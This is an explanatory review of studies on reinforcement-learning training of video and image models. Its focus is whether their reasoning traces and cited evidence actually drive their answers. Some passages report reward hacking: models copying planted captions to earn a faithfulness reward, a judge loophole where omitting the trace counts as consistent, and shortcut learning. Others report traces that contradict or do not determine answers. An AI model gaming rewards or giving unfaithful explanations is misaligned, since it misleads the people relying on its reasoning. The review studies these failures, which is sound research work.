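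Average accuracy also rose on five other reasoning benchmarks, from 38.9% to 40.5%. One of these, MINERVA, has human-written traces that could have provided an independent test of the steps, but Rasheed and colleagues report only answer accuracy on it. Their results therefore show better answers, and slightly better steps only on the measure that training rewarded.

In one example from the paper, the models must work out what time a computer monitor shows while a medical team looks at a whiteboard. The model trained on accuracy alone finds the right segment but picks a frame in which, by its own account, the monitor is not visible, and it still answers 7:30, which is wrong. The model trained with the step reward picks a frame that shows the monitor and correctly reads 7:53.

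Being able to request frames mattered more than the reward for requesting the right ones. When Rasheed and colleagues withheld all new images during training and testing, accuracy on Video-CoM-Bench fell from 68.7% to 60.0%.

### Separate rewards for perception and reasoning

*VIDEOP2R* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write an observation section about what the video shows, then a reasoning section and an answer, without requesting new frames. This roughly separates the perception steps from the inference steps.

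To make the SFT data, they started from Video-R1's pool of 260,000 questions:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote an observation, reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program discarded responses with the wrong format or a poor answer.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the question, the correct answer and the observation, without the video, and judged whether the observation contained enough evidence for the answer.

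This left 162,062 examples, of which 89,287 concern videos and the rest still images.

The same judgement then serves as the perception reward during reinforcement learning. An observation gets 1 if Claude rates it as sufficient to reach the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reasoning reward is the usual accuracy reward, which scores the final answer and not the inferences before it. Each section also has a format reward and a small bonus for keeping within a target length.

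Jiang and colleagues normalize the two rewards separately, as in Cao and colleagues' method for images. But instead of adding the two advantages, they apply the perception advantage only to the tokens of the observation and the reasoning advantage to everything after it. Four invented responses to the onion question illustrate the difference, ignoring the length bonus:

| Observation | Answer | Advantage for the observation | Advantage for the reasoning and answer |
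|---|---|---|---|
| Onion goes in, then the spoon stirs it | B, stirs (right) | +1 | +1 |
| Onion goes in, then the spoon stirs it | A, adds salt (wrong) | +1 | −1 |
| A cook stands at a stove | B, stirs (right) | −1 | +1 |
| A cook stands at a stove | C, puts on a lid (wrong) | −1 | −1 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the accurate observation in the second row would get −1 because of the wrong answer. Here, training reinforces the observation and penalizes the bad inference after it. Video-VER's bonus couldn't do this, because it went only to correct answers. But in the third row, training still reinforces the model's guess as good reasoning.

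Like Video-VER's judge, Claude can't check whether an observation is true. If the model wrote that the cook stirs the onion with a metal whisk, Claude could still deduce "stirs" and award the full point. The model isn't shown the correct answer during training, so it can't reliably invent an observation that supports it, but a lucky guess with a matching description would earn both rewards. The perception reward therefore measures whether the observation supports the correct answer, which is closer to consistency than to visual grounding.

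### What the perception reward changed

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 55.6% after SFT and 56.4% after GRPO without the perception reward. Adding the perception reward raised it to 57.4% when both rewards were applied to every token, and to 58.7% when each was applied only to its own section. More than half of the 2.3-point gain from the perception reward therefore depended on restricting each reward to its own section.

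The gain may come from better observations, or from the second reward giving the model more to learn from. Even when all the answers in a group are right, the observations may still score differently. Jiang and colleagues found fewer groups without a training signal when they used both rewards.

For the observations themselves, the perception reward rose during training, so they improved on the rewarded measure. Jiang and colleagues also gave VideoP2R's observations to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had it answer the same questions. The supplement to the preprint, *VIDEOP2R* (2025), gives the full results:

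| What the original model received with the question | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.1 |
| Observations it had written itself | 48.6 |
| Observations from VideoP2R | 55.5 |
| The video | 52.9 |

Training clearly made the observations more useful, so much so that the original model did better with them than with the video. This comes closer to an independent test, because a different model used the observations and no judge was involved. But it has much the same weakness as the reward, since an observation can contain the answer. For a question about how many books are in a backpack's main compartment, VideoP2R's observation includes the correct number, two, so the original model only has to pick the matching option.

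The test also doesn't include observations from the SFT model or from the model trained without the perception reward. SFT on 162,062 examples may account for most of the improvement.

A more independent measure is how often the reasoning and the answer disagree. Jiang and colleagues used Claude to extract the conclusion from each model's reasoning on the multiple-choice questions, and compared it with the final answer. VideoP2R's mismatch rate rose from 1.5% after SFT to 7.5% after reinforcement learning, while Video-R1's rose from 1.6% to 21.5% and VideoRFT's from 5.2% to 16.9%. The perception reward may have limited VideoP2R's increase, but the models also differ in their SFT data and trace format, and the results don't include VideoP2R trained without the reward.

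The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mismatch rate of 6.3%, so it looks far more consistent here than in the Video-R2 study. The prompts and scoring rules differ, and unfinished traces may have made it look less consistent there. VideoChat-R1, which had no SFT on written traces, had a higher rate, 11.7%. This makes it doubtful that reinforcement learning alone makes the original model more consistent, as the Video-R2 scores seemed to suggest.

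VCR-Bench was among the seven benchmarks, but Jiang and colleagues used only its 510 multiple-choice questions and scored only the answers. One example they print asks where a cat spends most of its time. The original model's output includes only the stool, the SFT model's includes the stool and the robot's thigh but gets the durations wrong, and the final model's gets both the places and the durations right. With step scores, they could have tested whether such improvements are typical.

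### Rewarding a summary of events

In *Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without SFT, to first summarize a video's events in order, then reason and answer. They used questions built from existing human labels of actions in instructional videos.

One version of the method rewards a summary for resembling the labelled sequence of actions. The other, which has no reference summaries, takes the summaries from the correct responses in a group and averages the word predictions at each position. Positions where the summaries agree with this average get full weight in training, and those with the most disagreement get half. This weighting changes each token's influence on training instead of adding a reward.

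The version without labelled summaries did better, with 54.3% accuracy against 48.6% with them and 42.4% for the baseline. A 3-billion-parameter model instead did better with the summaries (44.5%) than without them (43.9%). Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models already know enough about the videos that strictly imitating the labels holds them back.

They also compared the better version's summaries with the labelled sequences, which had not been used as a training target. A score for similarity in meaning rose from 70.3 to 79.8, and one for shared wording from 8.8 to 12.6. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that the steps improved on a measure outside the reward.

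The paper doesn't make clear whether the baseline was trained with ordinary GRPO or not trained at all, so the gain may not come from the new weighting. The model could also have learned the annotators' vocabulary from the questions, which contain labels such as "wipe screen" and "remove the label". Its summaries could then be closer to the references without being more accurate about the videos.

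Agreement between summaries doesn't make them true either. If every correct response mentioned the kettle, training would give that sentence full weight. The supplement to *Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding* acknowledges that the model might settle on consistent but partly invented summaries. It also includes a failure on a video of a shell game, where the summary mentions only that someone moves the bowls around. Without the individual swaps, the model gets the hiding place wrong.

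### The cost of scoring steps

Labelling actions takes a lot of human work. Rasheed and colleagues had people draw the boxes for the 3,000 GRPO questions, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro was unreliable at locating regions in videos, especially those containing text. Tracking software then followed each box through the neighbouring frames. Suitable videos were also scarce, since many questions about a single continuous scene don't require a closer look. Half of the 3,000 questions came from 70 hand-picked YouTube videos. Rasheed and colleagues expect both problems to limit how far the method can scale.

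A judge model requires far fewer resources. VideoP2R's judge added about 9% to the training time, from 16.5 to 18 hours per thousand steps. Jiang and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 200 observations. Claude matched the human labels 95% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched them 82% of the time. The model trained with the small Llama judge still averaged 57.4%, a point above the version without a perception reward.

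Steps can also be scored without labels or a judge. *ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) stops a trace after each step and has the model finish it four times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the correct answer. Starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, training with this process reward gave an average accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 57.6% for an outcome reward and 57.9% for an equal mixture of the two.

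The method saves on labels but needs more computation. With four responses per question and up to six scored steps in each, training can require 96 extra continuations per question. The score measures whether a step helps the model reach the answer. The kettle sentence wouldn't interfere with that, because the model could still conclude that the cook stirs. Wu and colleagues report only answer accuracy, so their results don't show whether the steps became more truthful.

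Extra rewards don't always help. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, step-level consistency checks tended to make GRPO training unstable, and *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) found no consistent benefit from process rewards in small models.

Checking an action against a label has a clear advantage over judging prose, because persuasive wording can't change whether frame 963 is on the list. But the check covers only where the model looked, so in the swimming example the model could earn the full step reward and still misread the time. A judge can assess the model's description of what it saw, but a judge without the video can't tell an accurate description from an invented one that supports the same answer. Video-CoM could be trained with both kinds of reward, for example by checking the frame against the labels and then comparing the model's description with a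 human transcription of what the frame shows.

Checking whether any reward worked requires a separate measure. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about text, has a suitable design. A small model labels each step as faithful or unfaithful to the source and supplies the reward, while a different, larger model scores the finished traces. The comparison includes a model trained only on answers. A video version would need a final judge with access to the footage, or people to check the steps.

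## Whether answers depend on the evidence a model cites

A model can find the right frame, describe it correctly and still choose its answer for some other reason. The rewards behind Video-CoM and VideoP2R can't detect this. Detecting it requires testing causal dependence, for example by removing the evidence the model cites.

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (November 2026), Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, to cite a time span and a bounding box for every step of a reasoning trace. They then blacked out the cited boxes and asked the same questions again.

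### A time and a place for every step

Each step in these traces contains a short question, an intermediate answer, a time span, the coordinates of a box, and the numbers of any earlier steps it depends on. For the cooking clip, a step might contain the question "Where is the spoon?", the answer "in the cook's hand", and the coordinates of a box around the spoon at second 12.

The training traces came from two datasets. The first, *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019), contains 20,000 simulated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop. It includes questions about what happened, what caused it, what will happen next, and what would have happened without one of the objects. Each question has a small program that runs on the simulation's record of objects and events. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran these programs and turned every operation that picked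 out an object or event into a step, so the resulting traces are almost exact.

The second dataset, NExT-QA, consists of real videos and has no such record. Qwen2.5-VL-7B received 16 frames, the question and the correct answer, and wrote two to four observations, each naming something visible and the frame it appears in. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then drew the boxes.

The models answer yes or no to each option separately. All were first trained with SFT on traces, and some were then trained with GRPO using the usual answer and format rewards. Both stages used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

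### How the cite gap works

The test takes three runs per question:

1. The model answers with the video intact, and the program records every box it cites.
2. The model answers again with those boxes blacked out.
3. It answers a third time with boxes of the same sizes blacked out on the same frames, but in random positions.

The model writes a new trace each time, and only its answer counts. The third run is the control, since a black box can disturb a model wherever it lands. Among the answers that were correct in the first run, the test counts how many become wrong, or "flip", in each of the other two:

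$$\text{cite gap} = \frac{\text{flips with cited boxes masked} - \text{flips with random boxes masked}}{\text{answers correct on the intact video}}$$

On CLEVRER, masking the boxes a model cites flips 97 of every 1,000 correct answers, while masking random boxes flips 45, a gap of about 5 percentage points. On NExT-QA, the counts are 23 and 21, a gap of only 0.2 points. Each result is pooled over five models.

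The two pools contain partly different models, but the contrast is just as clear within a single model. The model trained with SFT on a mixture of both datasets has a cite gap of 0.089 on CLEVRER and 0.003 on NExT-QA.

The table gives the pooled results along with two further tests that remove whole objects. It computes the gaps from unrounded rates:

| Dataset | What the mask removes | Flips per 1,000 | Flips per 1,000, control | Gap |
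|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | Cited boxes | 97 | 45 | 0.053 |
| CLEVRER | Decisive objects, on every frame | 563 | 67 | 0.495 |
| NExT-QA | Cited boxes | 23 | 21 | 0.003 |
| NExT-QA | Named entities, on every frame | 102 | 55 | 0.047 |

Even on CLEVRER, about nine in ten correct answers stay correct when the cited boxes are masked. A citation usually covers only one or two of the 16 frames, so the model can often find the same object in the others. Masking the decisive objects throughout the video changes more than half the answers.

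### Boxes that pass a grounding check

Citations are usually evaluated by checking whether the box is in the right place, and by that standard the models do reasonably well on both datasets. On CLEVRER, 76% to 78% of the boxes from the four models trained on CLEVRER traces match the named object. On NExT-QA, Grounding DINO finds the named entity on the cited frame in about 90% of steps. In those steps, the model's box matches the detector's 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% for a random box of the same size.

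The NExT-QA check is lenient, though, because it uses the same detector that drew the training boxes. One of the researchers judged 301 steps by hand and found the box on the named entity in only 52% of them.

The gap is still small, between −0.001 and 0.011 depending on the model, on questions where every cited box matches the detector's, so misplaced boxes don't explain it. Blacking out every frame flips 29% of the models' correct NExT-QA answers, so the models don't simply ignore the video. Among the answers that flip, masking the cited boxes flips 4.5% and masking random boxes flips 3.9%.

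The random-box control could hide a difference, because NExT-QA boxes are large and a random box covers 38% to 40% of the cited area on average. But when the random box misses the cited area completely, the gap is at most 0.006.

A better explanation is that the evidence appears in many frames. The detector finds the entities named in the trace in 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a NExT-QA citation covers two frames. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore added an entity-track test, which blacks out every detection of those entities across all 16 frames, along with the cited boxes. The control blacks out boxes of the same sizes placed away from the entities.

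In the two models given this test, the mask flips 102 of every 1,000 correct answers, compared with 55 for the control. The gap is larger, 103 per 1,000, on options where the right answer is "yes". The gap also remains when the control boxes mostly land on another entity, so the result isn't merely a contrast between the main subject and the background.

The models' output under masking fits this explanation. When the cited box is blacked out, the models cite it again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually cite another place on the same frame instead.

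### Why the training predicts a small gap

Nothing in the NExT-QA training made the answer depend on the cited box. The teacher model had the correct answer in advance and could support it with any relevant observation. In a hand check of 100 training traces, 92 contained only steps that involved locating and describing things ("Where is the white dog?"), with no step about causes.

Each trace also served as two training examples, one with the correct option and the answer "yes", and one with a wrong option and the answer "no". Since the steps were identical in both, the model could only determine the right answer by comparing the option with the steps or the video. It could learn to write the expected citations and judge the option separately.

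One part of the training was meant to connect the trace to the answer. In half the SFT examples, the program corrupted an intermediate answer, perhaps by changing a colour, and penalized the model for still giving the correct final answer. But the program never altered a box, so this part did not train the model to use the boxes.

The trained models show the same pattern. In another hand check of 100 traces from two models, only five contained a step that did more than locate or describe something. The steps supported the model's verdict in 63 traces, contradicted it in three and had no bearing on it in 34. They supported 50 of the 79 correct verdicts and 13 of the 21 wrong ones, just over 60% in each case, so in this small sample a reader couldn't use the trace to tell which verdicts to trust.

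CLEVRER differs from NExT-QA in the content of the training traces, the length of the citations and the number of frames that show the evidence. The entity-track test shows that repeated evidence matters, but it can't isolate the effects of the other two differences. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest training on CLEVRER with traces written like those for NExT-QA, and on NExT-QA with citations that follow an entity through the whole video.

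### What GRPO changed

For the model trained only on CLEVRER, GRPO raised accuracy from 0.851 to 0.870, averaged over three runs. Most of the gain came from questions about causes. But the average overlap between the cited boxes and the objects they name fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.66. In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence in agents that search long videos. Outcome-only training raised the agents' accuracy faster than it raised the share of searches that reached the annotated evidence.

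Cite gaps from before and after GRPO on CLEVRER exist only for the mixed training data:

| Measure on CLEVRER | SFT | SFT + GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| Flips, cited boxes masked (%) | 16.5 | 7.8 |
| Flips, random boxes masked (%) | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Cite gap | 0.089 | 0.042 |
| Ratio of the two flip rates | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Share of the video masked (%) | 2.4 | 1.4 |

After GRPO, the gap and flips under the random mask both halved, so the ratio hardly changed. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy conclude that GRPO made the model more robust to black boxes in general, rather than less reliant on the evidence it cites.

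Their other results support this only in part. The GRPO model cites smaller boxes, so the test removes less of the video. That can't be the whole reason for the drop in flips, because flips also fell, from 18.8% to 11.7%, when the mask covered the annotated evidence, which is the same for both models. The rate for that mask's control fell from 9.4% to 5.0%.

GRPO also shifted the model towards answering "yes". Its correct answers rose from 888 to 1,094 on items where "yes" is right and fell from 794 to 664 on items where "no" is right. The cite gap fell from 0.088 to 0.029 on the "yes" items, but only from 0.106 to 0.074 on the "no" items. A model biased towards "yes" will tend to give that answer whatever the mask covers, so this bias may explain part of the apparent robustness.

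On NExT-QA, the gap was close to zero before and after GRPO. It went from 0.003 to 0.004 with the mixed data and from 0.003 to 0.001 with NExT-QA traces alone. Training on answers did not reward the model for using its citations.

### The cost of writing the steps

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained a model on the same mixed questions but without traces. After SFT, its accuracy on CLEVRER was 0.906, compared with 0.739 for the model that wrote traces. On questions about causes, the model without traces scored 0.970 and the trace-writing model 0.648. A second run of each gave similar overall accuracies, 0.903 and 0.758, and GRPO raised the trace-writing model to only 0.771.

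The loss seems to come partly from mixing two styles of trace, since the model trained only on CLEVRER traces reached 0.851. However, that model trained on 8,800 CLEVRER traces and the mixed one on 4,400, so the amount of training may also matter. On NExT-QA, writing traces made little difference. The two runs without traces scored 0.826 and 0.849, and the two with traces scored 0.845 and 0.846.

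Models that write no trace also depend on the evidence. When the mask covers the annotated evidence on CLEVRER, the gap is 0.067 for the mixed model that gives only answers and 0.063 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 0.062 to 0.094 for the five trace-writing models in the CLEVRER test. A positive cite gap therefore shows that a trace cites pixels that matter to the answer, but those pixels might matter just as much if the model wrote no trace.

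### Process rewards that made no difference

Because GRPO rewarded only the answer and the format, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried rewarding the steps. Starting from the model trained on CLEVRER traces, they added three process rewards:

- A grounding reward measures how well the cited boxes and times overlap with those in the reference trace.
- A matching reward pairs the model's steps with the reference steps, whatever their order, and scores the similarity of each pair. It subtracts a penalty if the steps reverse a dependency.
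- A necessity reward deletes each step in turn, along with any steps that depend on it, and measures how much this lowers the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer.

The necessity reward comes closest to rewarding causal dependence. A step adds 1 to the total if deleting it lowers the probability by more than 0.1, and subtracts 0.5 if the drop is 0.02 or less. The reward is this total divided by the number of steps. For example, if deleting the four steps of a trace lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 respectively, the reward is (2 − 0.5)/4, or 0.375.

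This reward could penalize the invented kettle in the cooking trace, but it would penalize a true, unnecessary remark about the kitchen just as much.

| Training after SFT | Runs | Accuracy | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format rewards | 3 | 0.870 ± 0.001 | 0.660 ± 0.006 |
| GRPO, all three process rewards added | 2 | 0.867 ± 0.004 | 0.667 ± 0.001 |
| As above, without the necessity reward | 1 | 0.866 | 0.637 |

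The process rewards had no clear effect on accuracy or grounding, and they didn't make answers depend more on the decisive objects. When the mask removed those objects from every frame, the gap was 0.50 with ordinary GRPO and 0.49 with the process rewards. Applying the rewards to the tokens of each step didn't help either, and at full strength it lowered accuracy to 0.842 and overlap to 0.607.

In the first pair of runs, the process rewards raised box overlap by 0.017, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.021. But a second run of ordinary GRPO beat the first by 0.015 with only the random seed changed. The interval accounted for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so repeated runs were essential for judging the gain. Some of the smaller differences in the GRPO-CARE and Video-R2 experiments could also come from this variation.

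A small benefit could easily have gone undetected in two or three runs of 1,000 steps each. The matching reward comes from *H-GRPO* (Peh, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which reports better accuracy and better steps on still images with the same 3-billion-parameter base model. Rewarding steps also improved accuracy in Video-CoM and VideoP2R, but with 7-billion-parameter models and on different tasks.

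### Whether GRPO teaches shortcuts

In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported that GRPO harmed the reasoning of this same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on CLEVRER. They trained it with outcome-only GRPO on 1,000 questions about what would happen without a certain object. They called an answer option observational if a model can judge it by describing the original video and ignoring the object's removal, and inferential if the model has to infer something the video doesn't show. In one video, for example, a green cube keeps a yellow cylinder from hitting a metal sphere, so a model has to infer that the cylinder would hit the sphere if the cube were gone. By their count, 74% of the training data was observational.

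After GRPO, accuracy on inferential options fell from 73.9% to 63.1%, while accuracy on observational ones held steady or rose. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model unlearned genuine reasoning because the shortcut usually earned the reward. If the test's 1,224 inferential options were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, so the 10.8-point drop is too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. However, the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

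Their rule for sorting the options is also rather crude. It classifies an option as observational if the option's event occurred in the original video, even if removing the object would have prevented that event. In that case, describing the video would give the wrong answer.

To fix this, they first train a second model to take the shortcut, using questions with the "without this object" condition deleted. They then train the main model on the full questions with the KL penalty reversed, so that it moves away from the shortcut model instead of staying near its own starting point. The resulting model, VideoThinker-R1, answered 79.1% of the single-answer "what if" questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for ordinary GRPO and 44.7% for the base model. Ordinary GRPO raised the overall score by 20 points but lowered accuracy on the inferential options.

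Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained the same base model with outcome-only GRPO on 1,500 CLEVRER questions and found no collapse. They also tested the released VideoThinker-R1:

| CLEVRER accuracy | Base | Outcome-only GRPO | VideoThinker-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| What caused it | 0.702 | 0.939 | 0.824 |
| What happens next | 0.764 | 0.900 | 0.836 |
| What if an object were missing | 0.712 | 0.820 | 0.848 |

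GRPO improved accuracy on every type of question and made the answers depend more on the video. Blacking out every frame lowered the GRPO-trained model's accuracy by 47 points, compared with 28 points for the base model. The gap from masking the annotated evidence rose from 0.063 to 0.119. These results make a general decline in reliance on visual evidence unlikely.

However, these scores combine all the options of each type, so they don't directly test the shortcut claim. Wu and colleagues also saw the overall score rise, and their drop appeared on only about a tenth of the options. A shortcut that relies on describing the original video would also make a model more dependent on the frames, so both sets of results could be right.

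Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained their model differently. They used a different prompt, questions of all four types, and LoRA, which may have limited how far the model could move from its starting point. They call the result a failure to replicate under different conditions, not a refutation. A simple next step would be to score their model separately on the inferential options.

### What masking leaves untested

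The cite gap measures whether an answer needs certain pixels, but it can't show that the model reached the answer through its trace. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy didn't alter the text of the traces, whereas *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* does this for text models by cutting the reasoning short. They also didn't test whether the cited boxes would be enough with the rest of the video hidden.

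The test masks all of a trace's citations together, so it can't show which ones the answer depends on. If a model cited the onion, the spoon and a kettle that isn't in the video, and its answer flipped when all three boxes were masked, the kettle citation would count toward a positive gap even if it had no effect on the answer.

A model can also have a positive gap when most of its citations are wrong. The model trained only on NExT-QA traces puts 15% of its boxes on the right object in CLEVRER, yet it has a cite gap of 0.030. CLEVRER scenes are sparse, so a random box often covers empty tabletop, while even a misplaced citation may cover some object. When the random box also covered an object, the gap fell to 0.007, with an interval that includes zero. For the four models trained on CLEVRER traces, the gap stayed between 0.034 and 0.083.

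In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, an audit from August 2026, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues show how noisy such tests can be for a single question. They studied an agent that retrieves frames from long videos, has Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe them in text, and answers from the descriptions. They replayed the last part of this process three times with the retrieved frames intact and three times with the frames scrambled beyond recognition, and counted how often the answer differed from the original.

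Scrambling the frames changed 63.9% of answers, but replaying the intact frames also changed 34.6%, mainly because the descriptions came out differently each time. The actual effect of the evidence was therefore the difference, 29.3 percentage points. Testing only scrambled frames would have made it look more than twice as large.

The average effect was nearly the same in three separate runs of the audit. The scores for individual questions were much less stable. Let *d* be the chance that an answer changes with scrambled frames, *s* the chance that it changes with intact ones, and *k* the number of replays of each kind. The standard deviation of a question's score is

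$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d) + s(1-s)}{k}}$$

For a question with the average rates and three replays of each kind, this comes to 0.39, which is larger than the effect of 0.29. Ten replays of each kind would reduce it to 0.21. In practice, scores for the same question in different runs correlated at only 0.55 to 0.59. The method can therefore show that an agent tends to use its evidence, but three replays can't establish whether a particular answer depended on it.

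The score was also a poor indicator of whether the agent had found the right part of the video. If one question's evidence overlapped the annotated moment and another's didn't, the first had the higher score only 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. An answer can depend heavily on irrelevant frames. The annotations are incomplete, and the agent cited no evidence from the annotated moment for 293 of its 568 correct answers. Some of those answers probably relied on other valid evidence, and others may have been guesses.

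A low score also does not prove that the video was irrelevant. AlHamidi and colleagues scrambled only the frames that the agent retrieved, so the answer could still rest on earlier tool outputs or on what the model already knew. The small cite gap on NExT-QA is similarly ambiguous, because the model may ignore the cited box, or it may use the box but find the same content elsewhere when the box is removed.

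Replay noise should matter less for the cite gap, because Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy always take the model's most likely next token and report averages over thousands of answers. But the citations are unstable. On NExT-QA, masking random boxes left 96% to 98% of answers unchanged, but when the answer stayed the same, the model cited the same box again in only 52% to 55% of steps. A small disturbance elsewhere in the frames would often have changed which boxes the test blacked out.

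## The same question in images and text

A video model receives only a few frames, and some of its training questions have several sensible answers. These features alone could reduce the fidelity of its traces. If they are the cause, the same kind of training on still images or text should leave traces intact. In experiments with small open models, that training often reduces fidelity too, although the results are more mixed for text than for images.

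### Falling consistency on still images

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 32,000 questions about spatial relations and 15,000 about counting objects. Some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, and the right format alone earned 0.1. During training, they tested the model on five sets of questions about images, for example which of two objects is closer to a third.

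The researchers use "faithfulness" to mean think-answer consistency, or whether a response's answer matches the last judgement in its trace. Qwen3-32B checks this for each response. It and two other judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the test. For the training runs, the researchers plot the share of all responses that have both a correct answer and a trace that reaches it.

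Accuracy rose during training, while faithfulness generally fell, even on ordinary questions. The paper shows these trends only as curves, so it is better evidence for their direction than for their size. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in random seed, sometimes more than between runs with different training data.

These runs had no KL penalty, so consistency can fall even without the penalty, which accounted for much of the inconsistency on SEED-Bench-R1. They also had no SFT on written traces. In the Video-R2 experiments, GRPO might have just undone what SFT had taught, but that can't explain a decline in a model that never had the SFT.

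### Planting a false claim

Zhao and colleagues also tested five released models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including Video-R1, by adding false text to the input. In one version, they put a false caption before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs." In the other, they began the model's own trace with such a claim, and the model had to continue from there.

Both versions lowered accuracy substantially. An uninformative caption ("This is an image.") made little difference, and a correct one raised accuracy, so the models were responding to the text's content, not just its presence.

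When a trace was given a false opening, many correct answers followed reasoning that still argued for the wrong option. The models that best withstood the false text were also the least consistent, even on unaltered questions. This complicates the idea that an answer should depend on its trace, because a model that follows its trace will also follow an error planted there. A model that ignores its trace can still answer correctly, but its explanation will mislead the reader. To avoid both problems, the model has to correct the error in the trace before answering. Vision-R1 did this in one example, where the false opening put a boat far from some potted plants. The model went back over the scene, concluded that they were next to each other and answered accordingly.

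When the researchers suppressed Video-R1's reasoning, its accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the five tests, but its answers became much less certain. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible tokens, rose from 0.26 to 3.05 on one test. Some of this increase may be uncertainty about how to word the answer, but the reasoning evidently made Video-R1 more confident without making it noticeably more accurate.

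Four proprietary models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from current open training methods, not from the task itself. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers couldn't insert text into these models' traces and instead instructed the models to start from the false claim. These models also reason privately before they respond, so the visible trace may be a cleaned-up account of a decision already made.

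Consistency didn't guarantee a correct answer here either. In one example, a caption claimed that a picture contained zero bananas. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, but treated the question as a logic puzzle in which the caption should take priority, and answered zero. The count was correct and the answer followed from the trace, but the reasoning in the trace wrongly favored the caption over the image.

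### When the faithfulness reward taught copying

To make the model more robust, Zhao and colleagues added captions and openings to 40% of the spatial and counting questions during training. Half of the added texts were correct, so the model couldn't succeed by always treating them as false. This training made the model much better at resisting false captions but helped less with false openings. Faithfulness still diverged from accuracy.

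They then changed the reward so that a correct answer counted only if a judge model found it consistent with the trace. Without the added texts, the new reward kept faithfulness close to accuracy, and on ordinary questions it generally raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. But the model relied too heavily on misleading text in the tests.

Combining the new faithfulness reward with the added texts made training unstable. In one example, a picture shows carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but the caption calls them celery. The model trained on the added texts alone wrote its own description of the picture and answered "carrot sticks". The model also trained with the faithfulness reward repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks".

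Zhao and colleagues suggest that copying correct text was an easy way to earn the full reward. The rule also removes an incentive to resist false text. Suppose a picture contains three chairs and the planted opening says five. An answer-only reward gives full credit to a model that answers "three" without correcting the opening. The new rule gives no credit for that answer unless the model also corrects the trace, which is harder. A model that copies a correct opening still earns the full reward.

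The judge's instructions contain another loophole, since a response with no trace counts as consistent. If the reward used the same instructions, a model could earn it by omitting the trace.

### Two measures for text

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* removes perception from the problem by studying text models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 kinds of generated puzzle, including geometry, arithmetic and operations on grids of numbers. They measured two properties of the reasoning traces.

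The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), tests how much the model's answer depends on having the whole trace. A program cuts the trace off after each token and records the probability *p* that the model then gives to its original answer:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the trace, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose a model answering the onion question gives "stirs" a probability of 0.25 for the first three-quarters of its trace and 0.95 after that. With natural logarithms, its CIR is about 0.22. If the probability instead starts at 0.85, because people usually stir onions, CIR is about 0.01.

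A trace can be relevant even if its score is low. If the first sentence settles the answer and twenty more follow, most of the cuts come too late to change anything. A misleading trace might still change the answer, as it did in the text models Cox and colleagues tested.

The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is meant to measure verifiability. A program deletes any explicit statement of the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then tries to infer the answer twice, once with the question and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. This is a weak form of verification because a trace with missing or false steps can still score 1 if it points clearly to one answer.

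During training with outcome rewards, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and its SR fell on 17, so the effect varied by task. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

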